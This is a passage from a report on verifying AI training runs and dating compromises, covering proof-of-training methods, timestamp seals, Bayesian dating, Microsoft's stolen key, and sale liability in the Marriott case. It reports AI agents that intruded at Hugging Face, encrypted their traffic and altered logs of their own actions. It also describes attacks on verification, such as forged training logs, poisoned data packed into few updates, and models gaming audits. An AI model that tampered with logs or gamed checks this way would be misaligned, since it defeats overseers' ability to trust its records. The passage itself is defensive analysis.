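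*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) described further weaknesses. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed both resistance to attack and use on large models as unsolved.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes another attack, one more relevant to disputes about dates. A developer replaces examples in a training log with different ones that change the model in almost the same way. A seller might use this to produce a log that omits a poisoned file. This would be much harder if the laboratory had sealed the real log during training, before anyone knew which file would cause trouble.

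#### Proof-of-training-data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, responded with a stricter method, proof-of-training-data. It is meant to stop even a cheat who is willing to spend more on computing than the original training cost. The developer gives the checker the data, code and checkpoints, and must derive the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data, from the data itself:

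*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the examples and *r* is a short number that the developer chooses. Changing a single example changes the seed, and so changes the starting weights and the order of examples. A cheat can't design examples to push the weights in a particular direction, because the weights at each step depend on a seed that doesn't exist until the examples are final.

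The checker also tests whether each checkpoint remembers the examples it has supposedly just learned. The test compares the model's error on such an example with its average error on examples it never saw:

memorisation = average error on unseen examples − error on this example

In experiments with a 124-million-parameter model, memorisation of training examples was highest at the first checkpoint after the model saw them. Choi and colleagues used this to detect false histories made by joining two training runs or inventing checkpoints in between. The new tests used about 1.3% as much computing as the original training, not counting any training the checker repeats.

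The memorisation test can't detect secretly added data, because the checker doesn't know which examples to try. Repeating part of the training can reveal it, if the checker picks the right part. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions and so can't yet detect backdoors planted that way. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would be such an addition. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, because the data doesn't exist before training starts.

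Another problem is that the checker sees the developer's private data. *PoLO* (2025) avoids this by embedding a watermark at each stage of training. Each watermark depends on the previous checkpoint, so the checker can verify the chain without seeing the data.

#### The methods of 2026

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed an attack that stayed within the limits of whatever check it faced. It got past each of three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning and proof-of-training-data, in at least one setting. Their own method compares gradients instead of the finished weights. They measure how much gradients differ between honest runs on different chips and reject larger differences. The developer must commit to the whole training history before learning which parts the checkers will repeat.

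None of the attacks tested against OVIG succeeded. It added 14.3% to the computation, and keeping evidence only every 2,000 steps cut storage by a factor of 1,996 compared with keeping it at every step. However, with evidence kept that rarely, a failed check dates the deviation only to within 2,000 steps. OVIG also relies on most checkers being honest and doesn't cover attacks on the optimiser's saved state.

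The software in Liu and Sharma's *Training Witnesses* (2026) adds a signed entry to an append-only chain for each training update. Each entry contains hashes of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. The software also repeats a random sample of updates. In tests on models with up to 2 billion parameters, it increased training time across two chips by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

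Liu and Sharma designed their chain to make research results easier to trust, but it could also be very useful for dating compromises. A checker can use it to test whether the model trained on a particular document, and because the entries are in order, an investigator could presumably find the first update that used the document. If the laboratory had also sealed the chain with an outside timestamp every day, the investigator could date that update.

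In reported tests, the software detected harmful amounts of undeclared data almost every time while repeating only 1% of updates, but the data was spread evenly over the training run. If each undeclared update has a 1% chance of being checked, the chance of catching at least one of *n* is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 92% for 250 documents in 250 separate updates, but only about 10% if an insider packs them into ten updates. Repeating 10% of updates would raise the latter chance to 65% but would take more computation.

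The practical version also depends on a small, disguised program running on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma assume that nobody can copy, alter or imitate this program, which is a strong assumption if an intruder has had months to study it.

#### Mathematical proof instead of repetition

Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove a statement about a secret without revealing the secret. In principle, a developer could use them to prove that a training run was correct without showing anyone the data or the weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an image model. At that speed, proving the 143,000 steps of the Pythia run mentioned earlier would take about four years, and each step of a large language model would take far longer to prove.

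Liang and colleagues' proofs cover a finished checkpoint's performance but not its training. Generating a proof for the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. A laboratory could use such a proof to show, without handing over the weights, how a sealed checkpoint responds to a known trigger.

The developer must commit to the checkpoint before seeing the auditor's questions. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed why by building a model that scored over 99% on audit data its developer had seen and under 30% on new data of the same kind. They judged six of nine published certification schemes at least partly vulnerable to such tricks.

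### Poisoned files, stolen keys and new versions

A seal proves that a file hasn't changed since the laboratory sealed it, but the file may already have been compromised by then. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) made the same point about checking training with hashes, which guarantees only that the developer used the stated data. If an intruder edits a training file in April and the laboratory unknowingly seals and trains on the edited file in May, the file will match its seal and an honest proof of training will pass.

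This is a serious objection to using seals as a defence, but a much weaker one to using them for dating. A seal on a poisoned file proves that someone had poisoned it by the day it was sealed, so the sealing date can serve as the late limit.

Frequent seals can narrow the range of dates that old backups give for a change. In the earlier example, the laboratory had a clean backup from 2 April and an altered one from 16 April. Suppose it also sealed the file's hash every day, without keeping extra copies. If the clean backup matches every seal up to 8 April and the altered one matches every seal from 9 April, the intruder changed the file between the seals of 8 and 9 April. The interval shrinks from 14 days to one, and the hashes take up 32 bytes a day. This works only if nobody else edited the file in the meantime, since a file with other changes would match neither backup.

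A dishonest seller could also seal both a clean model and a backdoored one in May, deliver the backdoored one, and later show only the seal on the clean one. RFC 3161 tokens don't name the requester, so the buyer might never learn that the backdoored model was sealed too. A public log in which the laboratory signs every entry makes this harder, especially if the sale contract identifies the delivered model by its hash.

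#### When someone steals a key

A thief who has the laboratory's signing key can sign a tampered model but can't backdate the signature, because the timestamp service supplies the time. Older signatures therefore remain useful. Adams and colleagues suggest treating a signature as valid if its timestamp is earlier than the day the laboratory revoked the key.

That rule can accept forged signatures when the theft of a key goes unnoticed. If someone steals the key in February and the company cancels it in August, a signature from April passes even though the thief may have made it. Investigators also have to date the theft, and distrust every signature made since the last time the company can show that the key was safe. Sigstore's short-lived certificates reduce this problem, although a thief who takes over the account behind them could still get new ones.

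Theft of the timestamp service's own key is worse, because the thief can forge tokens with any date. Adams and colleagues say that no token signed with that key can be trusted after the theft, and suggest getting tokens from two services. They also recommend timestamping old tokens again from time to time, because every key eventually becomes too weak.

Hash functions also become less secure over time. The 2001 standard used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples, and researchers have since found ways to make two different files with the same hash under either. Someone could make a clean file and a poisoned one with the same hash, seal the clean one, and later replace it with the poisoned one. A laboratory that sealed files with an old function should seal them again with a newer one while people still trust the first seal.

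#### When the laboratory changes the model itself

Legitimate fine-tuning changes a model's hash just as tampering does. If the buyer in the invented case fine-tuned the model in August without sealing the result, the file on the server in December would not match any seal, whether or not an intruder had also altered it. To check for tampering, the buyer would have to repeat the August training from the last sealed checkpoint, so the buyer should seal and keep the August data, settings and optimiser state along with the new weights.

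## How certain a date can be

Few companies will have sealed everything that later turns out to matter. Investigators therefore often rely on old checks that could have missed the intruder and on logs that start too late. They can still estimate when a compromise began, but they have to be careful about periods with no evidence of an intruder.

### Clean, nothing found, or no records

Sometimes investigators have evidence that no compromise occurred before a certain date, and that date sets the early limit of the dating interval. More often they have searched and found no evidence of a compromise, which makes an early start less likely but doesn't rule it out. If no records survive from a period, they learn nothing about it from searching.

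Hugging Face's notice of 16 July 2026 contains two of these statements. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (apps that users host on the site), and its software supply chain was "verified clean". The second claim is stronger because it rests on a comparison. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the company's published software packages matched their expected hashes. The agents had gained permission to change source code, so they could have tampered with it, but the review found no unauthorised changes.

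Hugging Face would have needed a trusted earlier hash of each public model to make the same claim about those models. Even "verified clean" applies only to the published software at the time of the check, and only if the agents hadn't altered the list of expected hashes.

News reports blurred the distinction. The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure* overstated the company's claim by reporting that the public models "were not tampered with". Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) understated it, reporting only that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with its supply chain.

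Hugging Face's wording became firmer eleven days later. The summary of its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), quoted by Schneier on Security, states that apart from five datasets, no customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages "were affected". Supporting a claim like that requires either comparisons with trusted copies or logs complete enough to show any tampering. Dubach describes several of the company's results as "bounded findings". For example, Hugging Face found no changes to an internal database made from the machines it examined, but this doesn't rule out changes made from other machines.

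A search can miss much of what is in the logs. In the same investigation, the agents had split up and encrypted much of their traffic. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter of the secrets, such as passwords and keys, that investigators recovered from the same logs after reproducing the encryption key.

### A calculation over twelve months

Suppose a company sets up a training server on 1 January and discovers an intruder on it in December. The surviving logs begin on 1 October and show the intruder already there, so the intrusion began between January and September. A malware scan at the end of May found nothing, though it would have had a 70% chance of detecting this intruder if they had been there. Apart from that scan, nothing makes any of the nine months more likely than another.

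Ignoring the scan, the chance that the intrusion began in months 1 to 5 is 5/9, or 56%. Imagine 90 companies in this position, ten for each possible starting month. At 50 of them, the intruder was there by the end of month 5, and the scan would have caught 35 and missed 15. At the other 40, there was no intruder yet, so the scan found nothing. That leaves 55 companies with a clean scan, and the intruder was already inside 15 of them. A clean scan therefore lowers the chance to 15/55, or about 27%.

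This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. If *p* is the chance of an early start before the check and *d* is the chance that the check would have found the intruder, the chance after a clean result is:

*p*′ = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*)

The answer depends heavily on both numbers:

| Chance that the check would find the intruder | Early start 30% likely beforehand | 56% likely beforehand | 80% likely beforehand |
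|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 56% | 80% |
| 50% | 18% | 38% | 67% |
| 70% | 11% | 27% | 55% |
| 90% | 4% | 11% | 29% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top row has the same effect as having no records, since a check that can't find anything leaves the estimate unchanged. The bottom row is real evidence of absence. Most checks are in between.

The scan makes a late start much more likely, but it hardly shortens the interval. Months 6 to 9 now have a 73% chance of containing the start. An interval with at least a 95% chance of containing it must still include all nine months, because leaving out even month 1 lowers the chance to 94.5%.

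#### Where the two numbers come from

The company could estimate the detection rate by planting harmless test copies of the intruder's malware on similar servers and running the same scan. If the scan found seven out of ten copies, the estimate would be 70%, but with so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The chance of an early start would then be between 8% and 45%. If the scan found 70 out of 100, the range for an early start would narrow to between 21% and 33%. Testing common malware instead would be quicker but might overstate the detection rate, because scanners usually recognise it more easily.

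The detection rate may also depend on when the intruder arrived. Suppose longer stays leave more traces, so the scan had a 90% chance of finding an intruder who arrived in month 1, 80% for month 2, and so on down to 50% for month 5. The average is still 70% and the total for months 1 to 5 is still 27%, but month 5 is now five times as likely as month 1 to be the arrival date. The pattern could reverse if the intruder used the extra time to remove traces.

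The choice of the earliest possible month can matter even more. If the company had set up the server a year earlier, there would be 17 possible months before the scan and four after it. The chance that the intruder arrived before the scan would then be 81% without the clean result and 56% with it, so arrival before the scan would still be more likely. If instead the intruder could only have got in through a weak password that an employee created at the start of month 4, the chance would be 33% without the clean result and 13% with it. It's therefore worth finding out when the server and its weaknesses first existed, even if this leaves less time to study the scan.

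Epidemiologists date infections in a similar way. *A New Method for Estimating the Number of Undiagnosed HIV Infected* treats the time between a person's last negative test and their diagnosis as the period of possible infection. If the person's testing history is missing, the period starts at age 16 or 18 years before diagnosis, whichever is later. Missing records thus lengthen the interval, which correctly reflects the greater uncertainty.

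Tests of different sensitivity can also help date an event. In an example from *Interpreting HIV diagnostic histories into infection time estimates*, a person tests positive on a more sensitive test and negative on a less sensitive one on the same day, which points to a recent infection. The same reasoning is riskier with malware, because a file that one scanner finds and another misses may be new, but it may also be old and well hidden.

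### Forged traces and repeated sources

The calculation so far assumes that nobody planted evidence. Suppose investigators find a malware file dated month 3. Before they found it, the chance that the intruder had arrived by the end of month 3 was 16%, given the clean scan and the same detection rate for every month. Assume that an intruder who arrived by then would leave such a file in 40% of cases, and that one who arrived later would forge it in 5%. The file is then eight times as likely if the intruder arrived early, and the chance rises to 61%. If later intruders would forge it in 20% of cases, the file is only twice as likely, and the chance rises to 28%.

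Investigators will rarely know the forgery rate, but they can ask who could have created the file and who gains from its date. Some intruders interfere with records. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI's agents made a large effort to alter the logs of their own actions. In a dispute over a sale, employees of either side might also have a motive. Finding a copy of the file in an old backup that none of these parties could change would remove most of the doubt.

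It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. If the company had scanned the server with two tools at the end of month 5, each with an independent 70% chance of finding the intruder, two clean results would reduce the chance of an early start to 10%. If both tools searched for the same list of known malware, the second clean result would leave the chance near 27%.

News reports can be even less independent. The Decoder and Axios both wrote that the Hugging Face intrusion spread over a weekend, but they relied on the company's notice, so they add no evidence to it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* includes times from an outside monitoring service, which recorded the agents uploading files to two public repositories from 17:01 UTC on 11 July to 01:38 on 12 July. These times don't come from the logs that Hugging Face used to reconstruct the intrusion, so they are a separate check on when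 the agents were active. They don't help date the start of the intrusion, because the agents had got in more than 12 hours before the first upload.

### Why dates usually move earlier

Finding another trace can only move the late limit of a dating interval earlier or leave it unchanged. Suppose an intruder left one trace every month over a long stay, and investigators have a 50% chance of finding each. They have a 50% chance of finding the oldest trace, a 25% chance that the earliest they find is the second, and so on, so their date is one month too late on average. If their chance of finding each trace is only 25%, the average error is three months. In both the SolarWinds and OpenAI agents cases, further searching found earlier activity.

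A date can move later if someone shows that the oldest trace was forged or belonged to an unrelated intruder. New evidence that a system was clean can shorten the interval of possible dates by moving only the early limit later. Sometimes a correction extends the interval in both directions, as happened when Microsoft tried to date the theft of a signing key.

### The theft of Microsoft's signing key

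In 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 forged login tokens with a signing key stolen from the company. A well-funded investigation could not determine when the key was stolen. The case is one of the best public examples of this problem, although it involved ordinary systems rather than AI models.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft replaced such keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the process caused a major cloud outage. It had no automatic warning for keys that had been in use too long. When the State Department reported strange access to its mailboxes in June 2023, Microsoft at first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or compromised users' devices. Ten days later it found that the group was signing its own tokens with a Microsoft key.

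Microsoft had 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, ranging from an insider who took it when the company created it to an adversary with a quantum computer. For each hypothesis, a team tried to establish how the theft had happened and to prove that it could not happen the same way again and that Microsoft would now detect such a theft. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, the company was still investigating.

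#### The account that Microsoft corrected

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (September 2023) described in detail how Storm-0558 probably stole a signing key. According to the report, a signing system crashed in April 2021, and a software fault left the key in the crash dump, which staff moved to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 then took over the account of an engineer who had access to the dump. Microsoft had no logs of the theft because it had not kept them long enough, but called this sequence "the most probable mechanism".

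In March 2024, Microsoft acknowledged that it had found no such crash dump and corrected two other details. It now said the software fault had affected whether someone could move the dump out of the protected system, not whether the key was in it. It also said that moving such files had been possible in 2021 because no rule prohibited it, but that this had not been standard practice, contrary to what the first version suggested.

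The correction also widened the range of possible dates for the theft. In the September account, the theft had to come after the crash in April 2021, and according to the Board, the group's intrusion into Microsoft's corporate network lasted until August of that year, which would put the theft within about five months. Without the crash dump, the range is again the roughly seven years between the key's creation and its first known misuse.

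It isn't clear how likely Microsoft now considers the 2021 route. The Board reports that the company no longer thought the crash dump theory more likely than the others. Yet the "leading hypothesis" in the correction is still that the key left the protected system through operational errors and that the group reached it through an engineer's account. Both can be true, since the key could have left in some other file, but there is no more direct evidence for the broader hypothesis than there was for the crash dump theory.

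Microsoft realised soon after publication that its account was wrong and told the Board so in November 2023, but took four more months to correct it publicly. It had argued that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause would also think it had fixed the vulnerability. That seems right, and the errors also matter for dating, because anyone who relied on the September account might have searched for misuse of the key only from April 2021.

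Microsoft also found no sign of an intrusion into its identity system, but because the relevant logs were missing, this is only weak evidence that nobody got in. The Board recommended that cloud companies keep logs of access to such keys while a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires.

#### Affirmed Networks

The 2021 intrusion may have had an earlier stage at another company. Microsoft announced on 26 March 2020 that it was buying Affirmed Networks, which worked on 5G technology, and completed the purchase on 23 April. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 targeted an Affirmed engineer for their expertise and compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft later gave the engineer a corporate login, which the engineer used on the compromised device. The group captured a login token, used it to enter Microsoft's network as that employee, and looked for documents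 about Microsoft's cloud and login systems.

The parts of this history have very different support:

| Event | Date | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 compromises the Affirmed engineer's device | Before 23 April 2020 | Microsoft's belief |
| The group is inside Microsoft's corporate network | Between April and August 2021 | Microsoft's account to the Board |
| The group steals the signing key | Between 2016 and May 2023 | The key's creation and first known misuse |
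| The group first reads organisations' email with forged tokens | Between 2022 and 15 May 2023 | A 2022 software change and the oldest known access |

The last row has an early limit because Microsoft says its mail systems began accepting this kind of key for organisations' email only after a change in 2022. The group may have stolen the key long before then, or used it on personal accounts.

Microsoft has no direct evidence that the 2021 intrusion led to the key theft. It connects the two because it knows of no other time that Storm-0558 entered its network. That connection gives investigators a reason to look at 2021 first, but it depends on Microsoft having detected every intrusion by a group known for avoiding detection.

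A theory that traces the stolen key back to Affirmed is also true only if the group compromised the device before the purchase, used it to enter Microsoft's network, and took the key while there. If each step were 80% likely given the ones before it, all three together would be only 51% likely. Those percentages are invented, but a detailed account can easily seem more convincing than its weakest steps justify.

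### Civil and criminal standards of proof

How certain a date needs to be depends on what it is used for. In most civil cases in England and the United States, the party making a claim must show that it is more likely true than not, a probability above 50%. In a criminal case, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard that courts don't express as a number. US courts also use an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing evidence", for some civil claims.

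In the twelve-month example, there is a 73% chance after the clean scan that the intrusion began in months 6 to 9. If a court accepted the assumptions, this would meet the ordinary civil standard but fall well short of the criminal one. A jury that wanted to be 95% sure would need a scan with about a 96% chance of finding the intruder.

The assumptions deserve more attention than the threshold, though. Before the scan, an early start was more likely than not, at 56%, but only because the early period lasted five months and the late period four. A judge could reasonably refuse to call that proof. With the older server, the chance of an early start after the clean scan is 56% instead of 27%, so which side wins would depend on how far back the expert started counting. An expert should show the court the result under each plausible assumption.

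If no records survive, the side that must prove the date will usually lose, even if it is right. A criminal charge may not require an exact start date, but the timing of other facts can still matter, as it did for the espionage charges against Linwei Ding.

### How to word a finding

A report on a compromise should describe the evidence before giving a probability, so that readers can disagree with one without discarding the other. These examples avoid the most common ways of claiming too much:

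| Evidence | Too strong | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Published packages match hashes recorded before the intrusion | "The intruder changed nothing" | "The published packages match their earlier versions" |
| A scan on 31 May found nothing | "The server was clean on 31 May" | "A scan on 31 May found nothing; in tests it detected this malware 70% of the time" |
| The intruder appears in the first log entries, on 1 October | "The intrusion began on 1 October" | "The intruder was present by 1 October; no earlier logs survive" |
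| A theft in 2021 was technically possible | "The intruder probably stole the key in 2021" | "The intruder could have stolen the key in 2021, but no record shows when the theft happened" |

Dubach labels each claim about the Hugging Face incident as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. "Assessed" means a named source has interpreted the evidence and explained the basis for the interpretation. Dubach also recommends separate sentences for what intruders accessed, what they changed and what the victim published afterward, because evidence about one may not settle the others. These labels would have helped in Microsoft's case, where the crash dump theory was assessed, and how and when the theft happened was unknown.

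Words like "probably" mean different things to different readers, so a report should add a number or a range when the evidence supports one. For the twelve-month example, it could give the chance of a start in months 1 to 5 as "about 27%, or 8% to 45% if the detection rate comes from only ten tests", and state that both figures treat the nine months as equally likely beforehand. If the only evidence is an expert's judgement, a precise percentage would make that judgement look more reliable than it is.

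When the evidence changes, investigators should publish a dated correction that explains what they believed and why they no longer do. The Board asked cloud companies to correct significant errors promptly and to be open from the start about what they don't know. If a company has described the start date of a compromise as the oldest activity found so far, it can move the date earlier without withdrawing anything.

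## What the date decides when a company has been sold

Even a well-supported date doesn't settle who has to pay. After a sale, the buyer, the seller, their insurers, customers and regulators may all have claims against one another, and these claims depend on different dates. In the invented case, the buyer will argue that the seller is responsible because the breach began before closing. That conclusion is sometimes right, but it doesn't follow from the start date alone.

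The rules described here are the usual ones in England and the United States, but they vary between US states, and the parties can change many of them by contract. The three cases that test the rules involve hotel bookings, email accounts and telephone customers. These cases are still a fair guide for AI models, because a company that owns model weights is sold under the same kinds of contract as any other.

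### Shares, mergers and assets

When a buyer purchases a company's shares, the company remains the same legal person, with the same contracts, servers and debts. A customer with a claim against it over a break-in keeps that claim after the sale closes. The buyer doesn't normally become liable in its own right, but it owns the company that has to pay. The former owners keep the purchase price and owe nothing more unless they promised to pay more, misled the buyer or did something wrong themselves.

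In a merger, the surviving company automatically takes over everything the other company owned and owed. Buyers often merge the company they are buying with an empty subsidiary, and this keeps the purchased company's old liabilities away from the rest of the buyer's group.

In a purchase of assets, the buyer chooses what to take, such as the weights, the datasets and the brand, and generally takes on only the liabilities listed in the contract. The selling company still exists and keeps the rest. US courts make exceptions, for example when the sale is in effect a merger, when the buyer is essentially a continuation of the old company, or when the parties arranged the sale to defraud creditors. In practice, the selling company may pay the proceeds to its shareholders and close down, leaving claimants with no one from whom they can recover money.

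A buyer of assets can avoid the seller's old liabilities but still acquire a server on which an intruder has a hidden account. If the buyer connects that server to its own network, the intruder can get into that network too. That is a new compromise with its own start date, and the buyer may be liable for it.

### Which date each instrument uses

Suppose that in the invented case the parties signed the contract on 20 May and closed the sale on 15 June. Suppose also that the April explanation is correct, so the intruder got in on 3 March and nobody noticed until December. The buyer's position then depends on which promise, policy or deadline it relies on:

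| Instrument | Counts from | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Warranty that no breach has happened | Occurrence | False when the seller gave it, so the buyer can claim |
| Warranty limited to what the seller knew | The seller's discovery | True when the seller gave it, so the buyer has no claim |
| Indemnity for earlier breaches, expiring after a year | Occurrence and claim | The seller pays if the buyer claims by 15 June of the next year |
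| Warranty insurance | Occurrence, the buyer's discovery and claim | The insurer probably pays, unless the policy excludes cyber incidents |
| Buyer's cyber insurance, with closing as its retroactive date | Occurrence, and discovery or claim | The insurer doesn't pay, because the intruder got in before closing |
| Ordinary limitation period for a contract claim | Occurrence | Time runs from the day the seller gave the false warranty |
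| Limitation period with a discovery rule | Discovery | Time runs from about December |

#### Warranties and what the seller knew

A warranty is a statement of fact in the sale contract, for example that nobody has gained unauthorised access to the company's systems in the past three years. If the statement is false, the buyer can claim damages. In England these are normally the difference between the company's value if the statement had been true and its actual value. If a laboratory was worth £42 million with a backdoor and would have been worth £50 million without it, the buyer can claim £8 million.

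The seller usually gives its warranties at signing and often repeats them at closing. If an intruder first got in between those dates, only the repeated warranty is false. The buyer normally can't claim for problems the seller listed in a disclosure document.

Sellers often limit such a warranty to what they knew. In the invented case, the compromise was still undetected on 20 May, so the seller could truthfully have said that it knew of no breach. Dating the intruder's first login exactly would not help the buyer, because the warranty depends on what particular people knew that day. Contracts sometimes name those people, or count as knowledge what they would have learned by making reasonable enquiries. After a share purchase, the buyer holds the company's old emails, which may show that an employee had reported something odd.

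#### Indemnities that expire

An indemnity is a promise to reimburse a particular kind of loss, such as any cost arising from a breach that happened before closing. It can cover problems the seller has disclosed, and the buyer doesn't have to show that any statement was false. But it usually expires, often one or two years after closing, and the buyer has to give notice of a claim by then.

The buyer therefore has to show that the breach happened before the sale and make the claim before the indemnity expires. If the indemnity expires on 15 June and an engineer finds the backdoor on 16 June, proof that the intruder got in before the sale is useless. An extension helps only if the parties agree to it in advance, and the most useful length depends on how long that kind of intruder tends to stay hidden. The BRICKSTORM intrusions described earlier lasted 393 days on average, so if an intrusion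 of that length had begun shortly before closing, a one-year indemnity would have expired before anyone discovered it.

#### Warranty insurance and cyber insurance

Warranty insurance pays the buyer when a warranty turns out to be false. It lets the seller take the full proceeds of the sale instead of setting some aside for claims. Policies commonly cover ordinary business warranties for about three years. They exclude problems that the buyer's negotiating team already knew about. They often also exclude problems that arose after signing if the team learned of them before closing.

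If the intruder had first got in on 1 June, after signing, the exclusion would depend on when the buyer's team found out. A policy with that exclusion would not cover the intrusion if the team heard about it on 5 June, but the exclusion would not apply if nobody noticed until December.

Cyber insurance covers a company's own costs after an incident and claims that others bring against it. Coverage usually comes from the policy in force when the company discovers the incident or receives a claim, not the one in force when the intruder got in. Many policies also exclude incidents that began before a specified "retroactive date". In a new policy for a company that has just been sold, that may be the date the sale closed.

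The company's old insurance policy often stops covering new incidents at a change of control. The seller or buyer can pay for an extension, called a tail, during which the insurer still accepts claims about earlier events. Without a tail, a compromise that began in March, before the sale, and was discovered in December, after it, could be uncovered. The old insurer would no longer accept the claim, and the new policy would exclude it because the compromise began too early.

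Insurance policies commonly treat related incidents as a single incident that began with the earliest, so it matters whether there was one compromise or several. If one intruder edited the training file in April and an unrelated one swapped the model file in September, the buyer's new policy could cover the September incident. If the same intruder did both through the same hidden account, the insurer could date the whole loss from March and refuse to pay.

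Further investigation can also remove insurance cover that a company thought it had. SolarWinds revised the start date of its compromise from September 2019 to January 2019. A hypothetical policy with a retroactive date of 1 June 2019 would no longer have covered the incident after that change.

A buyer may want an early date for the compromise when claiming against the seller and a late one when claiming on its own cyber policy. Commissioning a separate expert for each claim would be unwise, because the seller or the insurer may be able to obtain both reports.

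#### Limitation periods and discovery rules

A limitation period is the time the law allows for starting a court case. In England, the usual period for a contract claim is six years from the breach, which for a false warranty is normally the day the seller gave it. The period starts even if the buyer doesn't know about the breach. Most sale contracts set a much shorter limit.

Other time limits run from discovery. Under England's Limitation Act 1980, if the defendant committed fraud or deliberately hid a relevant fact, time runs only from when the claimant discovered this or reasonably could have. An intruder's efforts to stay hidden don't give the buyer more time to sue an innocent seller, because the seller hid nothing. For many negligence claims, the Act allows three years from when the claimant learned the important facts, but sets a final limit of 15 years from the negligence.

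US law also has both kinds of rule. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives victims two years to sue an intruder, counted from the act or from the discovery of the damage. But in *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the five-year limit on government claims for civil penalties starts when the fraud occurs, even if the government discovers it later.

### Starwood and Marriott

Marriott announced on 16 November 2015 that it would buy Starwood, a rival hotel group, for $12.2 billion. The purchase closed on 23 September 2016. These dates come from the FTC's *In the Matter of Marriott International, Inc*, a complaint by the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission. It describes three breaches, each with a different relation to the sale:

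| Breach | When intruders were active | Relation to closing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment cards at Starwood hotels | From June 2014, for 14 months | Over before closing, and already public |
| Starwood's guest reservations | 28 July 2014 to September 2018 | Began before closing and continued after it |
| Marriott's own guest records | September to December 2018, and January to February 2020 | Began after closing |

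Starwood told customers about a payment card breach four days after Marriott announced its deal to buy the company. During the ten months before the deal closed, Marriott reviewed Starwood's security, including the failures that had led to that breach. Other intruders were in Starwood's network throughout the review, and nobody found them. A monitoring system raised an alert on 7 September 2018, when the intruders tried to export customer data. By then they had been inside for 788 days under Starwood's old owners and 714 days under Marriott. Their breach affected 339 million guest records, including more than 5.25 million unencrypted passport numbers.

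Sources differ by a day on when the intrusion began. The FTC gives 28 July 2014, while an analysis by the law firm Clifford Chance, *UK Information Commissioner Imposes Second Significantly Reduced GDPR Penalty* (2020), dates the intruders' first remote-control tool to 29 July. The difference doesn't matter here because the sale closed more than two years later.

#### Why the UK penalised less than four months

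The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined Marriott £18.4 million on 30 October 2020. Its press release, reproduced in WiredGov's *ICO fines Marriott International Inc £18.4million* (2020), traces the attack to 2014 but says the penalty covers only the period from 25 May 2018. The ICO imposed the fine under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which did not apply until that day.

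The penalised period ended on 17 September 2018, so it lasted 116 days, less than 8% of the intrusion. The closing date did not affect the period, which would presumably have been the same if Marriott had bought Starwood in 2013 or in April 2018.

For that period, the ICO held Marriott "wholly responsible". Stephenson Harwood's *An analysis of the Monetary Penalty Notice* (2020) quotes the ICO's reasoning that the intruder got in before the purchase, but Marriott had "an ongoing duty" to keep the systems secure. The ICO found too little monitoring of powerful user accounts and databases, weak control of critical systems, and inconsistent encryption. These failings were in how Marriott ran the systems in 2018, so the ICO did not need to blame it for the 2014 break-in.

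Despite the limited period, the case included people whose data the intruders first reached before 25 May. According to Clifford Chance, the ICO considered that these people continued to be affected by what the intruders did afterwards. The ICO also rejected the idea that a company stops being responsible for a system because it plans to retire it. Marriott had intended to move Starwood's data and shut down the old systems before the GDPR applied, but Stephenson Harwood report that the work took until the end of 2018. If Marriott had kept to its plan, the ICO might have had no GDPR case over this intrusion.

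The final decision in 2020 also made no finding about Marriott's checks at the time of the purchase, which left open whether it should have found the intruders before then. The ICO (2019) had criticised those checks when it announced that it intended to fine Marriott £99,200,396. In the 2020 decision, it accepted that a company may not be able to examine a competitor's systems in depth during a takeover, but said that such checks were not a "one-off" requirement. The fine fell for other reasons too. The ICO set a baseline of £28 million, took off 20% for mitigating factors such as Marriott's cooperation, and reduced the remaining £22.4 million because of the pandemic. Marriott did not appeal, though it admitted no liability.

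One part of the case did depend on the date of discovery. The GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data after becoming aware of it. Marriott knew about the incident in September, but learned that it involved personal data only on 19 November, when it decrypted two files that the intruders had deleted. It told the ICO on 22 November, and the ICO accepted this as in time. But the ICO rejected Marriott's view that the 72 hours begin only when a company is reasonably certain of a breach, because it is enough that the company can conclude a breach is likely.

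#### What US authorities ordered in 2024

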